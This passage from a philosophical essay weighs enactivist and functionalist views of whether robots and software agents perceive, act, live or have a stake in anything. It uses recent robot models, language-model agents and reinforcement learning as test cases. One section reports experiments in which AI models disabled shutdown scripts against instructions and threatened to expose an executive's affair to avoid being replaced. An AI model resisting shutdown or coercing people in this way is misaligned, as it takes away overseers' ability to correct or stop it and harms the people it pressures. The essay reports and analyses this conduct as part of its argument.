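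| All remaining living tissue | Ana is now a robot that perceives and acts | Nobody is left to perceive, unless the robot maintains itself |

The enactivist can't point to one cell whose removal makes the difference. That doesn't show there is no difference, since some men are bald even though no single hair's loss makes a man bald. The enactivist can point to a change in organisation, which happens when Ana's remaining parts no longer produce and repair one another and would still exist if they all stopped working.

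Functionalists have a better objection. After the last operation, Ana still catches a falling cup, says she saw it slip and worries about her grandchildren. The enactive view implies that she has stopped perceiving, even though everything we normally explain by her perception continues.

An enactivist can reply that "does the same work" is ambiguous. Part of a neuron's work is to keep itself alive. If the devices did that too, making their own replacements from raw materials, Ana would become an artificial organism, and enactivists could agree that she perceives. If the devices copy only the neurons' signals, they don't do all of the neurons' work. This reply is fair. The two sides disagree about which parts of a cell's work matter to the mind, and the functionalist thinks upkeep doesn't.

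It is also unsettled how similar two systems must be in function to share a mental state. Casacuberta and colleagues question the familiar claim that an octopus and a person can both be hungry despite having very different brains. They object that it compares hunger in broad terms but brains in detail. When hunger is also compared in detail, an octopus's may differ from ours as much as its nerves do.

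Some critics deny that silicon could even copy neurons' signals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reviews their arguments in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). One of them, the philosopher Rosa Cao, points out that neurons also communicate by nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Other research suggests that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, which a silicon device would not need to do. These facts make replacing neurons with silicon much less feasible than it sounds, but they don't refute a functionalist who allows devices of any material and complexity.

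Seth also reports an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, that the thought experiment begs the question. If consciousness depends on living neurons, Ana's consciousness would change as she lost them, perhaps without her noticing. That is possible, but it is harder to believe that Ana could stop perceiving cups in this way, because catching a cup and describing it are much of what we mean by perceiving one.

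### Searle's room inside a robot

Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and get back sensible answers, but the person inside understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer following the same instructions understands no more than the person does.

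One reply proposed putting the computer in a robot, with a camera to see with and arms to move, so that its symbols would have some connection to what they stand for. Searle first answered that this concedes his point that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the person receives now come from the camera, and some of those the person hands out drive the motors. The person doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match.

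But the person is only one component of the robot. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, so the person's failure to understand it is weak evidence about whether the whole robot does. Searle answered a similar objection by saying that the person could memorise all the instructions and do without the room. This answer works less well for the robot, because the camera and arms would still be outside the person's head.

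The argument also applies only to robots that work by following a program. Ziemke notes that Searle wanted AI researchers to study physical machines with some of the causal powers of living brains, and that later roboticists have done roughly that. Enactivists reach Searle's verdict on most robots because those robots don't maintain themselves, so they would also deny that a robot with no program, like a Braitenberg vehicle, perceives anything.

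### Dennett on real and as-if purposes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there is a deep difference between real and as-if purposes. We can predict what a chess computer will do from its physics or its design, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. He held that if this stance reliably predicts what a system does, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs and goals. He also thought that the stance picks out a real pattern in the behaviour, so observers can't attribute whatever beliefs and goals they like, and that someone who tracked only the computer's electrons would miss this pattern.

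In the 1980s Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has their body frozen in a capsule. To protect the capsule, they build a robot that can carry it around for 400 years, find energy, and deal with rival robots. The robot's goals all derive from the sleeper's, but it has to make decisions the sleeper never foresaw. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are only apparent because it exists to protect someone else, then so are ours, since natural selection shaped us to carry our genes.

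The enactive reply to evolved goals, that what counts is whether a system sustains itself now, also works here, because the robot could run out of power for a year and then carry on. Dennett could accept this and ask why it affects whether the robot has purposes, if we must attribute the same purposes to predict it either way. The best answer is that we can't use the intentional stance to determine for whom a failure is bad. If the robot drops the capsule, the sleeper loses everything, but it is hard to say what the robot loses.

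In *Varieties of agency*, Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp (2025) describe a compromise by the philosopher Wong, who argues that we need evidence about both an AI system's behaviour and its internal organisation to decide whether it is an agent. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which kind of organisation to look for.

### Wheeler on minds that reach beyond the organism

The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who defends a functionalist version of the extended mind, objected in the late 2000s to equating cognitive systems with living systems. If they are the same, a cognitive system can't extend beyond the living one. A bacterium, for example, ends at its membrane. A blind person's cane isn't alive, so on this view it can't be part of the system that perceives the kerb. Anyone who thinks minds sometimes include tools must therefore deny that cognitive systems and living systems are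 the same.

Di Paolo answered in 2009 that an organism and a cognitive system need not coincide, because cognition is a relation between an organism and its surroundings, and a relation has no location. This saves the claim that every mind needs a living body, because a cane can take part in perceiving if a living person is using it. But Wheeler can still ask why one of the parts must be alive if the others needn't be. The enactivist has to answer that the living part is the one with something at stake, so the argument again depends on the first premise.

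### Relevance and algorithms

In 2024 the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues gave a different reason for thinking that agents must be organisms. An organism faces a world in which almost everything is irrelevant and nobody has defined its problems. An algorithm can run only after someone has defined its problem and chosen the terms in which it is stated, so what is relevant must already have been picked out. Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can pick out what is relevant because they have to keep themselves alive, and that no set of rules can fully capture how they do it. In Gangopadhyay and colleagues' summary, algorithmic systems lack genuine agency and cognition because they have no problem of relevance to solve.

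Dennett told a story in 1984 that shows how hard the problem is. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore.

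Jaeger and colleagues' argument would now look weak if it were only about competence. Language models regularly pick out what matters in a loosely worded request, although nobody gave them a definition of relevance. A system can follow exact rules in its arithmetic without having a rule for what is relevant, just as a neuron has no such rule. A robot with a camera also takes in surroundings that nobody has sorted for it.

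Jaeger and colleagues can reply that such a system has learned what is relevant to people. A care robot that notices a wet floor has found something that matters to its patient, who could slip. This reply is good, but it makes their argument depend on whether the system itself has something at stake. Their point about rules and definitions then adds little to what enactivists had already said.

### Seth's claim about consciousness

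Seth's conclusion is about consciousness, and it leaves open much of what enactivists say about perceiving and acting. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and calls a system conscious if it feels like something to be that system. On these definitions, an ant that learns its way home across a desert is intelligent, and computers play chess, or a version of it. Seth could therefore agree that a robot finds its way by camera and pursues goals, and still doubt that it experiences anything. Likewise, someone who thinks that a bacterium acts needn't think that it feels anything.

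Seth defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle. He allows that something not based on carbon could be alive. In his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

Seth's case rests partly on rejecting the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computer that simulates a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and Seth thinks that simulating a brain would guarantee consciousness only if consciousness were a computation. A commenter in the forum discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation carries it out, so the remaining question is whether consciousness is more like rain or addition.

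He thinks it is more like rain because brains have nothing like the sharp division between software and hardware found in computers. Computers spend energy on keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program runs identically on any machine. Brains use so little energy that they probably can't be doing this, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy a mind from a brain like a file, but a weaker reason to doubt that a different kind of system could be conscious in its own way.

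Seth's other argument starts from the idea that experience is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is working. The regulation extends down to single cells, each of which has to keep itself intact, so he sees experience as rooted in staying alive.

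This could well explain why human experience is as it is. But Seth separates the claim that we can understand consciousness only in the light of life from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on life. He says the first is easier to defend. A robot could also make best guesses about its internal temperature and act on them, so an argument for the second claim must add that the robot doesn't rebuild itself.

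Kleiner presses this difficulty in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article. Many of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only for now, and engineers already build chips that run in continuous time and AI systems that use the same theory of prediction. A biological naturalist who relies on such a property may soon have to count a machine as conscious. Switching to another property that machines still lack would protect the view only until machines had that one too. Kleiner instead defines biological naturalism as the view that no formal description captures what makes an organism conscious. This definition avoids the dilemma, but it would be very hard to test and doesn't explain what being alive contributes.

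Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. This is close to Levin's continuum and has the same weakness, since borderline cases don't rule out a difference between the clear ones.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), which Seth also co-wrote, sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which they require a system to resemble a conscious being. The five levels are its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its surroundings. Ana is still conscious after her last operation if behaviour or computations are what matter, but probably not if organisation as an organism is. Chandaria and colleagues' model puts the probability that today's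 language models can be conscious anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions about the levels and the evidence. They present these figures to show how much depends on the assumptions, not as an estimate.

### What difference could meaning make?

In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) agree with enactivists that things have meaning for living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. But they think enactivism has a serious problem. Even if sugar matters to a bacterium, a chemist can explain every turn of its flagellum without mentioning that it does. If physics determines how the bacterium will move, the meaning of sugar can't affect its movement.

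In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object to treating meaning as a feature of how the whole organism works. They give the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a pattern in Sid's brain is enough to get him up the hill, they argue, his wanting to climb contributes nothing. They therefore require that purposeful behaviour differ measurably, at least in principle, from behaviour without a purpose.

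Froese and Taguchi's own proposal is that physics doesn't fix everything an organism does. They predict that if a living being had to pass through one of two identical slits in a wall, nobody could ever predict which one it would take on a given trial, however much they knew about it. Froese later turned this into the hypothesis that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. Motivation should then show up as unpredictability, which he proposes to measure by entropy:

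H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fly that turns left nine times out of ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per turn, and one that turns each way equally often has 1 bit. Froese cites evidence that the entropy of brain activity is lower in dreamless sleep than in waking life, and higher under psychedelic drugs.

The evidence fits the hypothesis but hardly supports it over simpler ones, since a waking brain also has more to respond to. A toy car that steers by tossing a coin has an entropy of 1 bit per turn but no motivation. A referee of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* made a similar point about an artificial agent that bases its decisions on quantum events. Froese and Taguchi agreed that unpredictability isn't sufficient for meaning, but they still hold that it is necessary.

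It is also unclear how random disturbances could help an agent do the right thing. Froese suggests that the body responds to them in ways that suit the situation, but *On motivating irruptions* (2024) argues that his theory has trouble explaining how they could help. If the body's organisation makes the response suitable, the motivation again seems to contribute little.

A less drastic answer is that the two explanations don't compete. "It swims that way because sugar keeps it alive" and the chemist's account can both be true of the same movement. The first also explains why bacteria with different receptors behave alike, which a list of molecular events in one of them doesn't. Hunger makes a difference in this ordinary sense even if physics determines everything that happens. But an enactivist who accepts this answer has moved closer to functionalism, because having something at stake then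 depends on how a system works. The remaining disagreement is about which ways of working give a system something at stake.

### Does the free energy principle single out organisms?

Seth's link between single cells and conscious experience relies on Friston's free energy principle, which also lay behind the DishBrain experiments. The principle starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of the states it could be in. Its surprisal is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of a sensory state s according to the organism's implicit model of itself and its world. If the model gives a body temperature of 37 degrees a probability of 0.95 and one of 41 degrees a probability of 0.01, their surprisals are about 0.05 and 4.6. Free energy adds a second term:

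F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess, and it is never negative. If the temperature is 41 degrees and D is 0.5, F is about 5.1. A better guess can bring F down to 4.6, but only cooling down can bring it close to zero. The principle thus treats perceiving and acting as two ways to reduce F.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that consciousness depends on biology but thinks the free energy principle is wrong about action. His example in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025) is the male funnel-web spider, which can live for years in its den ambushing prey. Staying in is the best way to avoid surprises, but a male that never goes out will never mate. Seth's general reply to such cases is that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith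 answers that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same. Corals are another problem, because they release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never sense whether they timed it well.

A defender could say that the male spider's model includes an expectation of mating, which makes staying at home the surprising option. But if we can add an expectation to match whatever an animal does, we can't use the principle to predict what it will do.

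Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese report two other enactivist objections in *The Problem of Meaning*. Critics think systems that minimise free energy don't learn, as organisms do, in ways that depend on their particular history. They also think such systems lack interactional asymmetry, since a description of two things influencing each other across a boundary doesn't by itself make either of them the agent. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to call enactivism and the free energy principle incompatible. In their view, enactivism explains where meaning comes from, and the free energy principle can supply a mathematical model of autonomy and adaptivity.

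The principle may also apply to too many systems to support a biological requirement. A participant in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* argues that if the principle is correct, language models are more likely to be conscious. Seth can answer that an organism minimises the quantity through a continuous physical process that helps to hold it together, whereas a language model's predictions do nothing to maintain the chips it runs on. That difference is real, but it comes from self-production rather than the equation, since a robot that doesn't maintain itself could reduce the same quantity as well as a spider does.

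## What the theories imply about present-day robots and software agents

Most of the robots discussed so far have one task. A Khepera avoids walls, and Beer's simulated agent catches circles. Developers now also build general-purpose robots, which fold laundry or make espresso on request, and software agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. These systems are much more capable than the machines enactivists had in mind when they developed their theories, so they help show which parts of the theories are about performance and which are not.

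### How one model folds a shirt

Many general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 4 billion of them are in a network that had already learned to connect pictures with text, and 860 million are in an "action expert" that produces movements.

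The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives a written task ("clean the kitchen") and the next step ("open the fridge door"). A separate network can add images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as the gripper closed on the fridge handle. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive motor commands, which is one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new set based on newer pictures.

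Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Roughly, it maximises the average of

log p(a | o, C)

where a is a recorded movement, o is what the cameras and joints registered just before it, and C is the instruction and other context. The recordings include people steering robots by remote control, videos of people doing chores, and earlier models' attempts, many of them clumsy or unsuccessful. People scored the attempts from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes. When the robot is at work, its instructions always include "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false". These labels matter a great deal. In a test with laundry, adding poorer examples kept improving the model if it had the labels, but could make it worse if it didn't.

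On tasks in the training data, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60 to 80 per cent of the time. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the developers had no folding data. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time. The operators controlled the arms remotely, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. Ai and colleagues also admit that with so much training data they can't always tell whether a task is new to the model.

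### Does the robot perceive, act or live?

If perceiving means building an inner description of a scene, there is a strong case that the robot perceives. The sensorimotor account also gives fairly good support for this. Whenever an arm moves, the picture from its wrist camera changes, and the model has to handle these changes to close the gripper on a sleeve. The model also adapts to what a particular body can do. People using the smaller training robots often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but on the industrial arms the model gripped it from straight above, which suits those arms better. Gibson would say that the same shirt offers different grips to different bodies.

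π0.7 learned mostly from movements that somebody else chose, but its training data pair the pictures with the motor commands. Held and Hein's passive kitten lacked this pairing, because it rode in a gondola and saw the stripes move without making the steps that moved them. The model's success suggests that a system can learn how movement changes its input from records of movement, without exploring for itself. O'Regan would also ask whether the robot uses what it detects in planning, and to some extent it does, since a version of the model chooses the next step from what the cameras show. Thompson would still deny that the robot perceives the shirt, because he thinks only a system that maintains itself can be a subject to which things appear.

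The robot does much worse on the three conditions of agency. It is hard to say which individual would be the agent. The same file of parameters can control many robots, and since October 2026 Physical Intelligence has offered to run its models on remote computers for customers' own robots. The arm, the file and the remote computer don't produce or sustain one another. People supplied the norms, namely the quality scores and the instruction to aim for 5.

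In one experiment, Ai and colleagues told the robot to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in a tub, the reverse of what it had always done in training. It followed this instruction far more reliably than earlier models. A person might also follow it, but would probably ask why, and might mind about the dishes. The outcome matters little to the robot, for which the reversed task is just another task. A functionalist can still say that the robot acts for something like a reason, since the instruction works like a wish and the processed images work like beliefs about where the dishes are.

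The robot isn't alive by Boden's standard or Varela's, because it uses energy but doesn't build or repair any part of itself.

### Language models and the agents built on them

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. A program picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. To turn the model into a software agent, developers put it in a larger loop. Suppose someone asks the agent to book the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday. The model writes a search command, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the results to the text. The model then writes the next command, and so on until it writes that the ticket is booked.

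Xabier Barandiaran, who helped formulate the three conditions of agency, applied them to language models with Lola Almendros in their 2024 paper *Transforming Agency*. They conclude that a language model is a linguistic automaton, or a library that talks, rather than an autonomous agent. It is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. Its parameters stay the same however many questions it answers. It also doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry because it isn't the lasting source of its exchanges with people.

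Some of these points have applied less well to software agents since 2024. Many agents work for hours after a single request, and some start tasks on a schedule or in response to an incoming message. Many also keep notes that change what they do later, so their activity affects them, although keeping notes is not self-production.

Barandiaran and Almendros are more interested in what happens when people and language models work together. Otto's notebook only returns what he wrote in it, but a language model can suggest the next sentence of a letter before the writer has decided what to say. If the writer reads it, thinks "yes, that's what I meant" and keeps it, it is unclear whether the model helped to carry out an intention or helped to form one. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because it lies between using a tool and forming an intention. This is consistent with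 their view that the model is not an agent, since the person still decides what to keep. But someone who accepts every suggestion without much thought has little more control than a user whose robotic arm moves mostly automatically.

*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) distinguishes five forms of agency, and on its classification language models have two of them. They can make things happen and can solve problems in pursuit of a goal. They only simulate taking part in a social exchange, they lack moral accountability in the core sense, and they entirely lack the biological agency of a system that maintains itself. A travel company that says its "agent" booked a ticket is using the word in one of the senses that apply, but it would be wrong to infer that the agent wanted the customer to catch the train.

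On the sensorimotor account, some software agents have at least a small part of what seeing requires, though far less than a robot that can walk round a table. A chatbot that only receives text can't explore anything by moving, but some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the pointer. When such an agent scrolls down, the text moves up, and when it opens a menu, the menu covers part of the page. These changes depend in regular ways on what the agent does, and it uses them to find things. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied.

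| Account | Robot run by π0.7 | Chatbot | Agent that operates a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving as skilled exploration | to a large extent | no | in a limited way |
| Acting, by the three conditions | no | no | no, though it initiates more |
| Acting for reasons, if functionalism is true | plausible | arguable | plausible |
| Living, by self-production | no | no | no |

### A reward set from outside

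Reinforcement learning is the part of AI that comes closest to enactive ideas. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, and Banafsheh Rafiee argue in a 2026 paper that it matches enactivism in several respects. The system gathers its own experience by acting, instead of learning from a fixed collection of examples labelled by people. It also evaluates its actions by their later consequences. But they think the match is only partial. Most importantly, someone other than the system defines the reward. Most such systems also still process their input before acting, and their designers treat the body as a device for carrying out decisions.

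Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards it uses are its own. The table applies these questions to several kinds of system and, for comparison, to an organism.

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Are the standards its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labelled examples | no | no |
| Planning program | only whether it has reached the goal | no |
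| Thermostat or other feedback controller | yes, from moment to moment | no |
| Reinforcement learner | yes, over time | no |
| Organism, on the enactive view | yes | yes |

Language models now belong with the reinforcement learners. Developers train them to imitate human text but also use reinforcement learning, for example on mathematical problems with answers that a program can check, and the resulting models often notice and correct their own mistakes. Rafiee and Sutton's classification is therefore out of date, since it places language models in the top row on the grounds that they imitate human text and can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. Developers still set the models' standards from outside, by choosing the problems and deciding what earns a reward.

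A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points when it arrives. It learns to maximise

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9. A short route over sharp gravel takes two steps and is worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1 points. A smooth route takes four steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. The robot learns to take the gravel, even if this ruins its wheels. If the designer subtracts 3 points at once for driving on gravel, the short route is worth only 5.1 and the robot learns to take the smooth one. The damage to the wheels is the same in both cases. It affects what the robot learns only because somebody put it into the reward.

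A robot that looked further ahead would protect its wheels even without a penalty, since worn wheels would reduce its later deliveries. But it would then be protecting them for the sake of deliveries, which count for it only because the designer rewards them.

Some researchers replace the external reward with an internal one. A robot might earn points whenever its predictions improve, so that it seeks out things it can still learn about. If its prediction error fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while it played with a ball, it would earn 0.2 points. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as progress, and it does free the robot from a fixed list of tasks. But a designer still decided what counts as success, as with the value modules that Froese and Ziemke criticise, and a robot that learned nothing would earn no points but would otherwise be no worse off.

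Rafiee and Sutton end by asking what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest that it could involve maintaining battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence. Competence could be lost because a network that keeps learning tends to overwrite old skills with new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A skill that such a robot never practised would therefore fade. This decay results from how the network stores skills, so nobody has to add a rule for it. It would make the robot's habits more precarious than those of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, but it would still be unclear who, if anyone, loses something when a skill disappears. A model whose parameters stay fixed during use does not have skills that fade without practice.

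### Does resisting shutdown show that something is at stake?

Some software agents behave as if they wanted to stay in existence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, in some runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where they read emails about a plan to replace them with another system. Many threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled the plan.

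At least two explanations for why models resist shutdown don't involve any concern for survival. An agent that has learned to finish tasks will tend to remove whatever stops it from finishing, including a shutdown. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of people who fight for their lives and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. Palisade reported that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, which fits the second explanation better than the first. The behaviour could be dangerous under either explanation.

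On the enactive view, we can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether it has anything at stake. That depends on what happens if the agent fails to prevent the shutdown. In these experiments, the parameters stay on the developer's computers, and anyone with access can start the model again. The agent acted as if it had something at stake, but on this view it had no more to lose than the battery robot in the table of energy stores.

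Macrine slightly overstates the point in writing that a language model's outputs have no bearing on its own persistence. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after many of them complained. The way the model had talked to people thus helped to keep it in service. But this doesn't show that the model maintains itself, since popular songs also stay in circulation because people like them, and songs don't maintain themselves.

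It would be harder to dismiss an agent that earned money by writing software and spent it on renting the computers it ran on. If it stopped earning, the hosting company would delete it, and no other copy would remain. Its computing would earn the rent that kept the computing going. Because each process would stop without the other, the agent seems to pass Barandiaran and colleagues' test for a self-sustaining network. It would depend on people to build and repair the computers, but most of us also depend on food and houses that other people made.

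An enactivist could object, as with the simulated cell, that the agent disappears only because something outside it applies a rule. The objection is weaker here because the agent really must keep paying rent, and this requirement isn't a line in its own program. If the agent also searched for work more urgently as its money ran low, it would be adaptive too. Enactivists who accept Varela's broad definition of autonomy would then have to take seriously the idea that it has a stake in continuing to exist, even without a body or metabolism. Those who require a biological body would still reject that idea.

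### Two claims that critics often made together

Critics of AI who base their arguments on the body have often claimed both that machines without living bodies would remain brittle, failing in situations their designers hadn't prepared them for, and that nothing would matter to such machines. Recent systems provide strong evidence against the claim about brittleness, but it doesn't follow that anything matters to them.

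In *Understanding Sophia?* (2022), the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that robots have no experience because they aren't alive. In the same paper he says that AI systems fail at questions that need common sense, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, and have no sense of anything ambiguous or ironic. Language models now answer such questions easily. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a character. Judges who chatted for five minutes with the model and a person picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

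Rafiee and Sutton repeat a more careful version of the claim about brittleness from a 2024 paper by Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has only watched traffic lights may predict that red follows yellow. But if the light breaks, the system "has nothing to fall back on", because it has never learned what it could do to change the situation. Software agents now regularly cope with broken things. When a command fails, they read the error message, try another approach and check whether it worked. A defender of the claim can reply that these agents cope because they act and see the results, which is how a system should learn, according to the argument. This is a fair defence of the idea that acting helps a system understand how things work, but it doesn't show that such understanding requires a living body.

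Robots are still less dependable than language models, but they are improving fast. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives results for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. The earlier model had never managed either task. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with 96 per cent success. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not say how many attempts this figure covers.

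The remaining failures are often where critics would have expected them. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) tests a robot model on simulated kitchen tasks. The model succeeded in 80.8 per cent of attempts at single tasks it had seen in training, 60 per cent at sequences it had seen, and only 30.6 per cent at new combinations. Competence can also be strangely uneven. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, an older relative of π0.7, and found that it took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a part onto a square peg.

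Robots are also slow to learn. Kanishka Rao, who directs robotics work at DeepMind, said in July 2026 that people often adjust after one or two mistakes and that robots are still far from this, as 财联社's *谷歌发布新一代机器人AI模型 剑指“灵巧性”难题* (2026) reports. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement. A person awake 16 hours a day would take about 17 years to live through that many. An enactivist might suggest that people learn faster because mistakes matter to them, but people might also learn faster because evolution and childhood have given them a better start. The difference in speed therefore isn't good evidence that having a stake is necessary.

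None of this shows that anything matters to the machines. Fuchs expected that machines might one day pass for human in conversation, but argued that they would still have no experience because they don't keep themselves alive. Performing better doesn't make a machine keep itself alive, so his view isn't refuted just because his examples are out of date.

But enactivists do lose an argument if the claim about brittleness is false. When machines were clumsy, enactivists could plausibly say that animals were skilled because they had something at stake. If a machine with no stake can fold a shirt, find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen and recover from its own errors, then a stake isn't needed to explain those abilities. Enactivists can still say that a stake explains why an animal does anything without being told to, or who benefits when it succeeds. Those claims are narrower than the ones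 many enactivists used to make, and harder to test.

### Why people treat machines as agents

People often respond to a machine as if it had a mind, even when they know it has none. Fuchs gives the example of people feeling sorry for a robotic lawnmower that cannot find its charging station. Normally people remain aware that they are only treating the machine as if it had feelings, but Fuchs thinks this awareness fades as machines become more lifelike, a development he calls "digital animism". He cites a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot that offers a form of psychotherapy. They knew it was not a person, yet they agreed with statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" about as often as patients do of human therapists.

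Macrine offers an evolutionary explanation. Throughout human evolution, anything that could keep up a fluent conversation was a living creature with a body to look after. Human brains therefore came to treat fluent, responsive speech as very strong evidence of such a creature. Language models produce this speech without having a body, and the brain still treats it as evidence of a living creature even after a person learns this. Similarly, in an optical illusion, two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

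The theory predicts that people's responses will depend on how closely a system imitates the signs of a living speaker, not on what they believe about it. Researchers could test this by varying how fluent and responsive a chatbot was and, separately, what they told people about it. If people who had learned how it worked responded much less strongly than others, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Macrine concludes that changing the design of these systems will do more good than educating users. Fuchs similarly wants AI systems to identify themselves as such and to avoid saying things like "I care" or "I'm sad". He also recommends that people use terms such as "simulated intentionality". Engineers would find this awkward in a workshop, because they need a quick way to say that a robot saw the cup but missed the handle.

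Neither explanation shows that the machines lack minds. A tendency to see agents everywhere would produce the same response whether or not an agent was there. Fuchs and Macrine both rely on the argument from self-maintenance to conclude that the response is mistaken. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept their psychological explanations and still think that users are sometimes right.

### Could anyone harm a robot?

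On the enactive view, people can damage a present-day robot but can't harm it. If someone smashes the arm of a shirt-folding robot, its owner loses money, but the robot has nothing to lose. Fuchs says that machines cannot die, but "only become defective". Deleting a language model or training it to behave differently doesn't harm it either, on this view.

This conclusion is only as secure as the theory behind it. If suffering depends on computation rather than life, a machine might suffer without having anything at stake in the enactive sense, but if Seth is right that only living things are conscious, it can't suffer at all. Some developers have taken small precautions because they are unsure whether machines can suffer. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Such measures have few drawbacks, and developers can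 take them without settling the question.

Larger measures could have serious drawbacks. In *Enactivism and the well-being of Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall (2026) describes a paper he wrote with Christoph Salge about proposals to give AI systems legal rights and duties. Benthall and Salge worry less about the systems' welfare than about companies using such duties to avoid responsibility. Suppose a software agent deletes a customer's records. If the law held the agent responsible, the customer could hardly collect damages from it, and punishment would mean nothing to it because it has no concern for its own future. Benthall and Salge base their view on enactivism, which they see as a middle way between functionalism and the view that minds need particular biological materials.

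The worry is justified, but one doesn't have to be an enactivist to share it. In many places a dog's owner is liable if the dog bites someone, even though the dog is alive and has plenty at stake. The law can likewise hold a company responsible for its software agent, whatever the agent turns out to be.

### Building a robot that would need persuading

If enactivists are right about what is missing, someone might try to build it. Di Paolo has remarked that people might have to persuade a truly autonomous robot to work for them. Such a robot would have its own needs, which a chore like washing dishes might not serve. Its owner would have to make the work benefit the robot, much as people do with horses and sheepdogs.

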